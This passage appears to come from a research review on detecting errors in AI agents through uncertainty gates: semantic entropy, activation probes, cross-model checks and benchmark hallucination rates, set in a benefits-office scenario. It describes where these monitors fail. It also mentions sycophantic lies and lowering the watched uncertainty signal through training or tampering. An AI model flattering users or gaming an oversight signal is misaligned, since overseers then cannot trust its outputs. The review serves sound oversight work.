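| Model and questions | Semantic entropy | Semantic Energy | Semantic Energy, all samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 |
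| ERNIE-21B-A3B, Chinese | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 |

The improvement is modest. Among unanimous answers, a threshold loose enough to release 95% of the correct ones would also release 80% to 88% of the wrong ones. Token probabilities have a similar weakness. Pawar and colleagues applied a token-based score to wrong answers whose samples all agreed, and 21% to 56% of them, depending on the dataset, scored as less uncertain than the typical correct answer.

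The theory for using logits to measure confidence is also incomplete. Adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the training loss, so training doesn't directly determine how high the logits should be. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits behave like a measure of confidence only because of side effects of how developers initialise and regularise a model. Semantic Energy also requires the raw logits. The log-probabilities that some commercial providers return aren't enough, because converting logits to probabilities removes the information about their overall level that the method uses.

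## Can a probe inside the model detect errors that its answers hide?

A probe looks for signs of error in a model's activations rather than in its answers. Building one takes four steps:

1. Run the model on a set of questions and record its activations at one layer and one token, often the last token of the answer. The record is a list of numbers, 3,584 of them for a model such as Qwen2-7B.
2. Label each answer right or wrong.
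3. Fit a simple classifier, usually a logistic regression, that predicts the label from the numbers.
4. Choose a threshold, and send outputs that score above it to review.

The logistic regression calculates

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**w** · **h** + *b*)))

where **h** is the list of activations, **w** is a list of weights, *b* is a constant and *p* is the estimated probability that the answer is wrong. If **w** · **h** + *b* comes to 2, *p* is 0.88, and if it comes to −2, *p* is 0.12. The model has already computed the activations, so the score costs almost nothing, whereas semantic entropy needs about ten extra answers.

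The method became popular in 2023, when Azaria and Mitchell published *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. Their classifier could tell true statements from false ones even on subjects left out of its training, but the title overstated the evidence. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment and found that accuracy fell by about 20% when they added negations to the statements, according to *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025). *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, by Orgad and colleagues, found that probes trained on one set of questions failed on others.

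### Probes that predict semantic entropy

Labelling answers as right or wrong is expensive, so Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes to predict semantic entropy instead. For each question, they recorded the activations for one answer, then sampled ten more answers to label the question as high or low in semantic entropy, without needing to know the right answer. The probes predicted these labels with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, and did nearly as well using activations from before the answer began.

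These probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness when both were tested on the kinds of question they were trained on. On new kinds of question, their average AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher, depending on the model, but semantic entropy itself did better than both.

But even a perfect probe of this kind would only reproduce semantic entropy, which misses the same errors. If all ten answers give the same wrong income, the training label is "low", and the probe learns to treat such cases as safe. Only a probe trained on correctness has a chance of catching them.

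### A test of common misconceptions

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested probes trained to distinguish correct from incorrect answers in 11 open-weight models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people get wrong, much like Koriat's misleading questions. They gave each model the dataset's ready-made correct and incorrect answers, recorded the activations at the last token, and tested each probe on questions it had not seen in training.

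The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.80 for the smallest model to 0.97. For four of the models, the paper compares them with scores based on the model's output:

| Model | P(True) | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

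In a separate analysis in the paper, semantic entropy scored 0.58 and the probes scored 0.77 to 0.92. Semantic entropy averaged 0.06 for correct answers and 0.12 for incorrect ones, so the model looked almost certain of both. Probes that Cho and colleagues trained to predict semantic entropy also failed to separate right answers from wrong ones.

The advantage of a classifier based on activations over P(True) largely disappeared on ordinary questions. In a rerun with Qwen2-7B, P(True) scored between 0.93 and 0.95 on science, fact-checking and common-sense questions, and the classifier scored between 0.91 and 0.97. On TruthfulQA, P(True) scored 0.48 and the classifier scored 0.93.

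That classifier was simpler than a logistic regression. The researchers reduced the activations to a few directions that varied most with correctness, then averaged the reduced activations separately for correct and incorrect answers. If a new answer lies at distance *d*₁ from the correct average and *d*₂ from the incorrect one, its confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(*d*₁ − *d*₂)). On Qwen2-7B, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.87 with 100 labelled answers and 0.91 with 400.

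A probe can find a pattern in the activations that the model does not use. To check for this, Cho and colleagues pushed Qwen2-7B's activations along the probe's direction while it answered questions. Pushing one way raised the model's error rate from 56% to 61%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 52%. Random directions changed it by less than a percentage point. The pattern therefore has some influence on the model's answers, but most of the errors remained. Another test traced the effect to at most five dimensions, but it used stored activations, so it only shows what changes the probe's output, not the model's answer.

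The biggest caveat is that the researchers supplied the answers, but an uncertainty gate has to score answers that the model wrote. When Cho and colleagues used Qwen2-7B's own answers to multiple-choice common-sense questions, the AUROC fell from 0.957 to 0.688. One likely reason is that supplied wrong answers include many that the model would never give, whereas its own errors are all answers to which it assigned a high probability. The lower figure comes from one model and only 199 answers, but it is a better guide to how a gate would perform. The comparison with semantic entropy has a related problem, because it used model-generated answers for semantic entropy and supplied answers for the probes.

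### What did the probe learn?

A probe can score well by detecting something that often accompanies errors, such as an unfamiliar subject. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* by having models complete factual statements, such as where a person was born. They separated two kinds of error. A model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together, or that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, with nothing in particular connecting them. To tell these apart, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. A large change meant the error came from an association.

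The table gives the AUROC of three detectors for Llama-3-8B:

| Detector | Errors without an association | Errors from an association |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia views of the subject's page | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views don't measure anything inside the model, yet they detected the first kind of error almost as well as the probe did, which suggests that the probe was mostly picking up how familiar the subject was. A lack of labels doesn't explain the weak result on the second kind, errors from associations, because Cheang and colleagues trained that probe on 1,000 of them. These errors made up about 1% of all errors on the least popular subjects but 29% on the most popular, so a test made up of obscure facts will overstate how well a probe detects errors.

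The result seems to conflict with the high scores on TruthfulQA, since many common misconceptions are also learned associations. But Cheang and colleagues tested the models' own completions, and Cho and colleagues also got about 0.69 when Qwen2-7B generated its own answers. The matching figures are a coincidence, since the models and tasks differed, but both results suggest that probes are much weaker on errors the model is likely to make.

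Probes can also learn the style of a test set. Cho and colleagues checked for this on TruthfulQA. A probe that used only answer length scored 0.54, and a full probe still scored 0.93 when they put phrases such as "To be precise" in front of the answers. These results rule out the simplest stylistic explanations. On HaluEval, another collection of right and wrong answers, even a probe on the tiny GPT-2 reached an AUROC of 0.98, but it reached only 0.58 on science questions. HaluEval's wrong answers probably share some obvious feature that has little to do with being wrong.

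A probe cannot use information that the model never received. If the claimant's new job is missing from the file, the model's activations contain no information about it.

### New subjects

Probes often fail on subjects that are missing from their training data. Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on each of seven question sets and tested it on the others. Probes trained on general trivia worked on other trivia, but those trained on biology and maths mostly worked only on their own subject. The activations clustered by task, and the difference between right and wrong answers was small by comparison.

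A probe can do worse than chance on question sets it wasn't trained on. When Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA alone, the probes' AUROC averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other question sets, and between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval. At 0.18, a wrong answer gets a safer score than a right one 82% of the time, so a gate would work better if it sent the outputs the probe approved for review instead of the ones it flagged.

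Researchers disagree about whether more varied training solves this. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho and colleagues found that training on several question sets raised the AUROC on a set left out of training to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five chat models tested, but barely helped the older GPT-2 models. Azizian and colleagues found that mixed training still left a substantial drop. At least two differences between the studies might explain this. Cho and colleagues supplied the answers, and they first reduced the activations to five dimensions, which alone raised the AUROC on new question sets by 0.10 to 0.14 with Qwen2-7B.

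Other results are just as mixed. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements did better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, than probes trained on MMLU itself. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes for Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five types of truth but missed sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Probes trained on every type together worked well on all of them. That is encouraging for known kinds of error, but it doesn't test how well the probes would detect a new kind.

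### Longer answers

An answer of several paragraphs can contain many facts, so one label for the whole answer isn't enough. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, had Claude search the web and label each name, date and citation as supported or not. Their probe scores every token as the model writes, and each name or date gets the highest score among its tokens. They also trained a stronger version that slightly adjusts the model itself. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

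| Test | Semantic entropy | Probe | Probe with adjusted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers (not in training) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Maths problems (not in training) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

These are among the best results for probes, and they come from the models' own answers. However, with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones.

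Even the stronger probe caught only 72% of the unsupported details in long factual answers when it wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones. At those rates, a gate using this probe at the benefits office, with its 1,000 renewals and 50 errors, would send 131 cases to review and release 14 errors, more than a quarter of the total. That is still better than the hypothetical gate at the start, which sent 200 cases to review and released 15 errors.

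The labels were also imperfect. When Obeso and colleagues inserted known errors into Wikipedia passages, their labelling method found 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged details as errors. The probes also target invented details, not real details that are wrongly connected or answers that contradict a supplied document. A claims agent could easily make either of those mistakes, for example by attributing one household member's income to another.

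### Agents

Published methods for predicting whether an agent will fail often report AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94, but much of that performance may come from recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks. An agent solved the first in nine out of ten attempts and the second in one out of ten. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts, but 0.50 within either task, because all attempts at the same task get the same score.

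They then tested probes on two open-weight models that had each attempted 500 programming tasks ten times. The probes used activations from after the first, third, fifth and tenth turns. Among attempts at the same task, the probes' average AUROC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. The data for one of the models were sufficient to rule out an AUROC of about 0.55 or more. The same activations revealed almost perfectly which software project the agent was working on and how long the run had been.

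Such a probe could still help an office decide which kinds of case to review, but it would be little use for detecting a mistake in a particular case. Mistakes may be easier to detect later in a run, since predictors based on the agents' visible behaviour reached 0.656 on complete runs, but by then the agent may already have acted.

### Model updates

Updating a model changes its activations, so a probe fitted to the old version may give wrong results on the new one. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tests probes for unsafe content on successive versions of two open-weight models. After an update, the probes still ranked inputs in much the same order, but a threshold set to give 5% false alarms no longer gave that rate.

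For example, suppose an update lowers **w** · **h** + *b* by 1 for every output. Under the logistic formula, an output that used to score 0.60 now scores 0.36, so a gate with a threshold of 0.50 releases it. A team that checked only the AUROC would miss this, because the outputs stay in the same order and the AUROC doesn't change.

Sometimes the ranking also gets worse. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reviews evidence that probes for a base model often work on its fine-tuned versions, with exceptions. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes that identified a text's author kept working after further training when they used activations from the text itself, but the training reorganised the activations at the point where the model forms its answer. Many error probes take their activations from around that point, so further training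 may make them less reliable.

The design of the probe also matters. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tested two designs on later versions of a model during its initial training. One design's AUROC stayed at about 0.75, while the other's fell from 0.67 to 0.56. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) used a method built for moving probes between models to transfer a probe from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to a 70-billion-parameter one. The transferred probe scored 0.948 on MMLU, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model. Transfer from the larger model to the smaller one worked little better than chance.

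### What a "low risk" score requires

Before an office can rely on a probe's "low risk" score, it needs labelled examples of the errors it wants to catch, taken from its own agent's work on real cases. If 5% of the agent's decisions are wrong, the office has to check about 1,000 decisions to find 50 errors, and far more to find 50 of a rarer kind.

The labels must also be based on evidence that the agent didn't have. A caseworker who checks a wrong renewal decision against the same incomplete file will mark it as right, and the probe will learn to classify similar errors as correct. Wage records that arrive months later could reveal the error and show how many similar ones the probe misses.

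The office should then test the probe on types of case left out of the training data, such as self-employed claimants or a new benefit programme. If the AUROC drops sharply, the office can put little weight on a low score for types of case the training data didn't cover. After each model update, the office has to record new activations, refit the probe and reset the threshold using newly labelled decisions. If a vendor updates the model without notice, the office won't know when to do this.

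## How often are models confidently wrong, and do better models do it less?

Better language models make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors tend to be confident. A gate that flags uncertain answers therefore has fewer errors to catch on a better model but misses a larger share of them. Most of the evidence comes from small open-weight models, because researchers can sample them with little compute and inspect their activations. For the leading commercial models, the published figures mostly show how often a model answers wrongly when it could have declined to answer, which is related to how often it is confidently wrong but not the same.

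### Errors that never vary

In 2025 Tan and colleagues studied self-consistent errors, their term for wrong answers that a model repeats every time. According to the summary in Althoubi's *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), Tan's team sampled 15 answers to each question and counted an error as self-consistent if all 15 were wrong and meant the same as the model's single most likely answer.

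Tan and colleagues compared models of nine sizes. As the models grew, self-consistent errors, where a model gives the same wrong answer every time, held steady or became more common, while other errors became rarer. Suppose a small model gets 300 of 1,000 renewals wrong and a larger model gets 150 wrong, and each makes 60 self-consistent errors. A gate based on semantic entropy would miss 60 errors from each model, which is 20% of the small model's errors and 40% of the larger model's.

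With Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied across samples and 0.46 for self-consistent errors. The 0.46 follows almost entirely from the definition. Semantic entropy is zero when all the samples agree, so self-consistent errors can never score as more uncertain than right answers.

The result for probes is more informative, because the definition of self-consistent errors doesn't prevent a probe from detecting them. A probe trained on the same kind of question scored 0.92 on errors that varied and 0.79 on self-consistent ones. The activations therefore contained some sign of self-consistent errors even though the answers didn't, but the sign was weaker than for errors that varied.

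### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model may repeat a wrong answer simply because it never learned the right one. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, set out to exclude that explanation, and several of the same researchers extended the work in *HACK*. Both studies use three steps:

1. Ask the model a factual question six times, with three worked examples in the prompt, and keep the question only if all six answers are right.
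2. Ask it again with a different introduction. One asks for accurate answers, for instance, and another is from a child who wants help with a school project.
3. If the answer is now wrong, measure how certain the model was, using the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two likeliest tokens, or semantic entropy.

The three main models in *HACK*, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, passed the first step on about two-thirds of the trivia questions and a third of the questions from real Google searches. When those questions had a new introduction, the models got 4% to 14% of them wrong. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and "meticulously accurate".

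Six right answers are reasonable evidence that a model knows something, but not proof. In a further check, pushing the models' activations towards the pattern typical of right answers corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the models had passed, compared with 5% to 7% on questions they had never got right.

Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions (those the model could answer) were highly certain, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. Such errors are a much smaller share of all answers. Mistral 7B, for example, got about 9% of the known search questions wrong. About 40% of those errors were certain by first-token probability and 20% by semantic entropy, so roughly four in every 100 answers to these questions were confident errors by the first measure and two by the second.

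"Highly certain" is also relative here, because the researchers set each threshold where it best separated right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of both. In one test by Simhi and colleagues, Mistral's threshold was a probability of only 0.5, and about 20% of its errors were above it. But the version of Mistral trained to follow instructions gave about 20% of its wrong answers a probability of 0.9 or more, close to the SNAP office's threshold of 0.92. The larger version of Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, was at least as certain when it was wrong as the version with 9 billion.

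These errors are partly systematic. *HACK* compared pairs of introductions and found that the highly certain errors overlapped far more than random selections of errors did. For Mistral on the search questions, the overlap was 41%, compared with 14% for random selections. So when an overseer rewords a prompt and gets the same answer, that is weaker evidence that the answer is correct than it seems.

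Methods that make a model decline a question when its answers vary or its entropy is high did well on errors in general but much worse on highly certain errors. Probes did only slightly worse on highly certain errors than on errors in general. The best method was a probe trained on data with extra examples of highly certain errors, though it was only one to five percentage points better than the alternatives.

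### When most of the answers agree

Many gates accept an answer if, say, 80% of the samples agree, so they can release an error even when the samples aren't unanimous. Ding tested that rule with data from 53 people on a graduate computer science course, who sampled 50 answers to each question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The figures below are for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. The last column, calculated from the other three, gives the share of all the model's errors that the 80% rule would release.

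| Model | Majority answer is right | At least 80% agree | Wrong when at least 80% agree | Errors released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 59% | 28% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 71% |

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, gave the most consistent answers but was no more accurate than the mini version. A gate would have released 71% of its errors. Many of these errors recurred when different people wrote the prompts. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who asked.

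The participants didn't record which version of each model they had used, so Ding repeated the comparison with known versions on 48 questions. Again, GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other more often than the mini version's did, at the same accuracy. A few of the questions may have wrong answer keys, which would make the models look worse than they are. The 48% figure is a poor estimate for current models because GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and answered without reasoning first.

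Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content on only 56% of the questions, and the mini version's did on 35%. Both models also chose option D less often than chance, regardless of its content. Shuffling the options between samples is therefore an easy way to expose some false agreement, but it only works for multiple-choice questions.

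A smaller test of three Claude models showed a similar pattern. On 88% of the questions, at least 80% of Claude Opus 4.7's samples gave the same answer, and 36% of those majority answers were wrong. For the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6, only 20% of such answers were wrong. The test used ten samples for each of 48 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain. The largest model was not the most accurate on these questions in either family. The results therefore show that agreement can rise without a rise in accuracy, but not that more accurate models are worse at signalling doubt.

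### The same model with reasoning on and off

Comparisons between models can't show what makes errors more consistent, because the models differ in size, training data and much else. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3, an open-weight model that can either answer directly or write out a chain of reasoning first, with the same weights. The study tested two sizes of Qwen3, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and four other models. Each model answered 1,171 problems in maths, science and general knowledge eight times, for a total of 74,944 samples.

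The main measure is the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem are identical:

*C* = Σ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

where *n* is the number of wrong answers, *n*ₐ is the number that give a particular wrong answer, and the sum covers all the different wrong answers. Suppose an agent gets a claimant's income wrong four times, answering $1,450 three times and $1,540 once. Then *C* is (3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (4 × 3), or 0.5. It would be 1 if all four wrong answers were the same and 0 if they were all different.

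Wrong answers coincided more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons:

| Questions | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (harder competition maths) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (competition maths) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
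| MMLU-Pro (many subjects, ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

If reasoning made no difference, the chance of an increase in all ten comparisons would be about one in 1,000. That slightly overstates the evidence, because the comparisons share problems and models, and several of the differences could be chance if taken alone. A more serious worry is that the model solves the easier problems with reasoning and is left with harder ones, on which wrong answers might match more often anyway. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. The increase was almost as large, and it appeared in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

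However, reasoning also made errors much rarer. On average, the share of problems on which the models got fewer than half of their eight samples right fell from 37% without reasoning to 14% with it. Multiplying these shares by the average chance that two wrong answers match gives a rough estimate of how often a model is both mostly wrong and repetitive. This estimate fell from about 14% of problems to 7%, so reasoning probably reduces confident errors, though by less than it reduces errors overall. The benefit was smaller on hard science questions. For the 8-billion-parameter model on GPQA Diamond, the estimate fell only from 31% to 26%.

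When reasoning was turned on, token probabilities changed more as a signal of correctness than agreement did. Althoubi fitted a simple model that predicted correctness from six signals, one of which was the log-probability of the answer's tokens. For the smaller Qwen3, a high log-probability raised the predicted chance that an answer was correct with reasoning off, but lowered it with reasoning on. One possible reason is that the language model settles on an answer during its reasoning, so the probability of the final tokens reflects only how firmly it settled. That may be a bad sign if the reasoning was wrong.

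The reversal needs some caution because it didn't occur in the larger Qwen3, where a high log-probability counted against the answer in both modes. The weights also measure what log-probability adds to the other five signals, including agreement, so a signal with a negative weight can still be mildly useful alone. Even so, an office that turned on reasoning in its claims agent would need to recheck any gate based on token probabilities.

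Agreement between samples still ranked answers well. On MATH-500, its AUROC was 0.92 for the smaller model with reasoning and 0.95 without it. On the other four sets combined, the figures were 0.81 and 0.87. Tan and colleagues reported 0.46, but that figure covers only errors that never vary between samples, whereas the higher figures cover all errors, most of which vary to some extent. Agreement can therefore rank answers well on average and still miss the errors that never vary.

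A low AUROC on a multiple-choice test can also make a confidence score look worse than it is, because no score can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. With four options, a model that knows a share *K* of the answers and guesses the rest has an accuracy of *K* + (1 − *K*)/4. Gemma 3 12B got 38.6% of the GPQA questions right, so by this formula it knew 18% of the answers, and more than half of its right answers were luck. Althoubi calculates that no score could then have an AUROC above 0.735. Agreement reached 0.605, which is still poor, but less so than a comparison with 1 would suggest.

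### Would a second model notice?

When a model keeps repeating a mistake, a different model may not make it. Tan and colleagues found that a second model consistently repeated only 9.6% of the first model's self-consistent errors. They used this difference to build a cross-model probe. The second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and the probe computes its score from both models' activations. If the second model learned the fact correctly, its activations may reveal a conflict that the first model's do not. The method improved detection of self-consistent errors in all three model families they tested.

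Because the probe needs activations from both models, an overseer can't use it on a closed model. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* describes a version that needs only text. It compares how similar a model's answers are to each other with how similar they are to answers from a few other models of about the same size. If the model agrees with itself but not with the others, its uncertainty score goes up. The method was tested with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks with long answers. When a model's own samples agreed, disagreement between models was higher for wrong answers than for correct ones.

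Less encouragingly, Ding found that when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both got a science question wrong, they often chose the same wrong option. This happened 67% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5, 71% with Sonnet 4.6 and 50% with Opus 4.7. Given how often each model chose each letter, the expected rate by chance was 27% to 38%. The Opus result is based on only 12 questions, so it could be due to chance.

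Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, found much the same with five open-weight models from three families. On 53% of the maths problems that more than one model got wrong, the models converged on the same wrong answer. Some pairs of models also agreed well above chance, with a correlation of up to 0.35, when given a string of random characters and told to choose A, B, C or D. Shared knowledge can't explain that agreement, so the models must also share habits of choosing.

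These figures conflict less than they seem to because they have different denominators. The 9.6% is a share of all of one model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions the second model gets right. The higher figures cover only questions that both models got wrong. If GPT-4.1 got about half of the 46 questions in Ding's comparison wrong, as it did overall, then Sonnet repeated roughly 40% of GPT-4.1's errors and Opus about 25%. Both shares are still well above 9.6%, but wrong answers match more easily when a question has only four options. The 9.6% may be closer for an open-ended question, such as a claimant's income.

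A second model is a useful check on errors that come from the first model's training, particularly if a different developer trained it. It can't help with errors caused by an incomplete file, because both models read the same file.

### Do models have their own misleading questions?

Self-consistent errors resemble the questions that most of Koriat's students got wrong. On those questions, students were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. In both cases the available evidence favours the wrong answer, so taking more samples only makes that answer look more certain.

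Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested something close to Koriat's idea that confidence follows popularity. They asked the five models yes-or-no questions, had them rate their confidence, and asked them to predict how other language models would answer. The models were better at predicting those answers than at judging what was true, and their stated confidence tracked agreement among models nearly as closely as it tracked accuracy.

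The clearest case came from 35 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. The models were right between 10% and 28% of the time, although guessing would have given 50%. But the exam contains only questions that leading models had failed, much as Koriat deliberately included misleading ones. The result therefore shows that language models do worse than chance on some questions, but not how common such questions are in ordinary work.

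Human crowds sometimes contain enough information to correct a mistaken majority. Suppose 80% of people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and the other 20% know it is Harrisburg. The informed people expect most others to get it wrong, so they predict 80% support for Philadelphia, while the uninformed predict 95%. The average prediction is 92%, which leaves 8% for Harrisburg. The "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer that gets more support than people predicted, so it chooses Harrisburg, which got 20%.

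When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues applied this rule to the language models' answers to the exam questions, the answer it rejected was right 80% of the time. The rule works only when a minority answers correctly and predicts that the majority will be wrong, which rarely happened among the models. The researchers suggest instead using predictions of agreement to flag risky questions for a search or a human reviewer.

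Koriat's model assumes that people draw on a common pool of considerations, so an answer that one person repeats is usually one that others give too. This assumption fits language models less well, because they share their errors less reliably. The 9.6% from Tan and colleagues is evidence of this, as is *HACK*, in which different models made mostly different errors on questions that both could answer. Many self-consistent errors may therefore be specific to one model, which would explain why a second model can catch some of them.

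Koriat's students were also less confident on the misleading questions than on those that the majority got right, so their confidence gave some indication of error. Semantic entropy can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones when a model's samples all agree. Probes are closer to the students' confidence, since their scores still separated right answers from many wrong answers that a model gave consistently.

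### The newest models

The best recent figures for leading models come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall that the AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026. Its questions cover business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, and models may decline to answer. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't fully right, including partial answers and refusals.

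Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. The rest of the table follows from those figures, with some rounding:

| | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

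Fable answered more questions correctly than Carbon, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong answers. If an office released every answer the models gave, and partial answers were rare, about 24% of Fable's answers would be wrong, compared with about 7% of Carbon's. Carbon would therefore be the safer choice for work that nobody checks.

The 22% is an upper limit on Fable's confident errors in this test, because the model may have given some of its wrong answers despite considerable doubt. A gate that sampled the model repeatedly might catch those errors. The figures measure how often models were wrong when they chose to answer, but not how uncertain those answers would have looked from outside.

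A low hallucination rate can also mean that a model declines to answer almost every question. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. A model that small can answer few of the questions correctly, so it presumably declined most of them. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the new version, 4%, but it wasn't among the top three on net score.

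Net scores have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test that November, even the best models scored just above zero, giving almost as many wrong answers as right ones. Less than a year later, Carbon scored 54 on a version that left out questions that had become too easy. So the best models now give far fewer wrong answers for each right one.

The improvement isn't steady across models, because developers can make a model answer questions it would otherwise have declined. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy but 15th for avoiding wrong answers. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. An office that upgraded from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 could therefore get more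 unreviewed errors, even though the newer model knows more.

Developers' own figures can be hard to use. Fortune (2026) compared archived versions of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra and found that the model's reported hallucination rate had changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours, while the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance, and it kept changing them afterwards. Astra did better in both versions, but Sol's rate went from about three times Astra's to nearly five times, so an office could not have used either version to predict how many errors its gate would need to catch.

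## Can uncertainty fall while the errors remain?

Yes, and the best-documented cause is ordinary training. Reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model after it has learned from text, tends to make outputs less varied whether or not they become more accurate. Grading that rewards guesses, training against the signal an overseer watches, and deliberate tampering can also lower uncertainty without reducing errors. If an office sees its claims agent's uncertainty drop after an update, it can't tell from the scores alone whether the agent has improved.

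### How reinforcement learning narrows the outputs

Developers mostly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train models for maths and programming. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program gives each one 1 point if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the tokens in above-average solutions more likely and those in below-average ones less likely. A widely used version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

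Reinforcement learning narrows a model's outputs because it gives the most reinforcement to the correct solutions the model already produces most often. Suppose a model gives one correct solution 60% of the time, a different correct solution 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. If correct solutions score 1 and wrong ones score 0, the average is 0.8, and both correct solutions score 0.2 above it. But the first appears three times as often, so in the simplest form of the method its logit rises three times as fast. The wrong solution becomes rarer, but the second correct one also becomes slightly rarer.

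On that problem the narrowing is mostly good, since errors become rarer, but it can be dangerous on other questions. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained an open-weight maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on about 17,000 problems. Entropy fell most on prompts like those in the training data, but it also fell on others. If a model's most likely answer to an unfamiliar question is wrong, a narrower distribution makes it give that answer more often.

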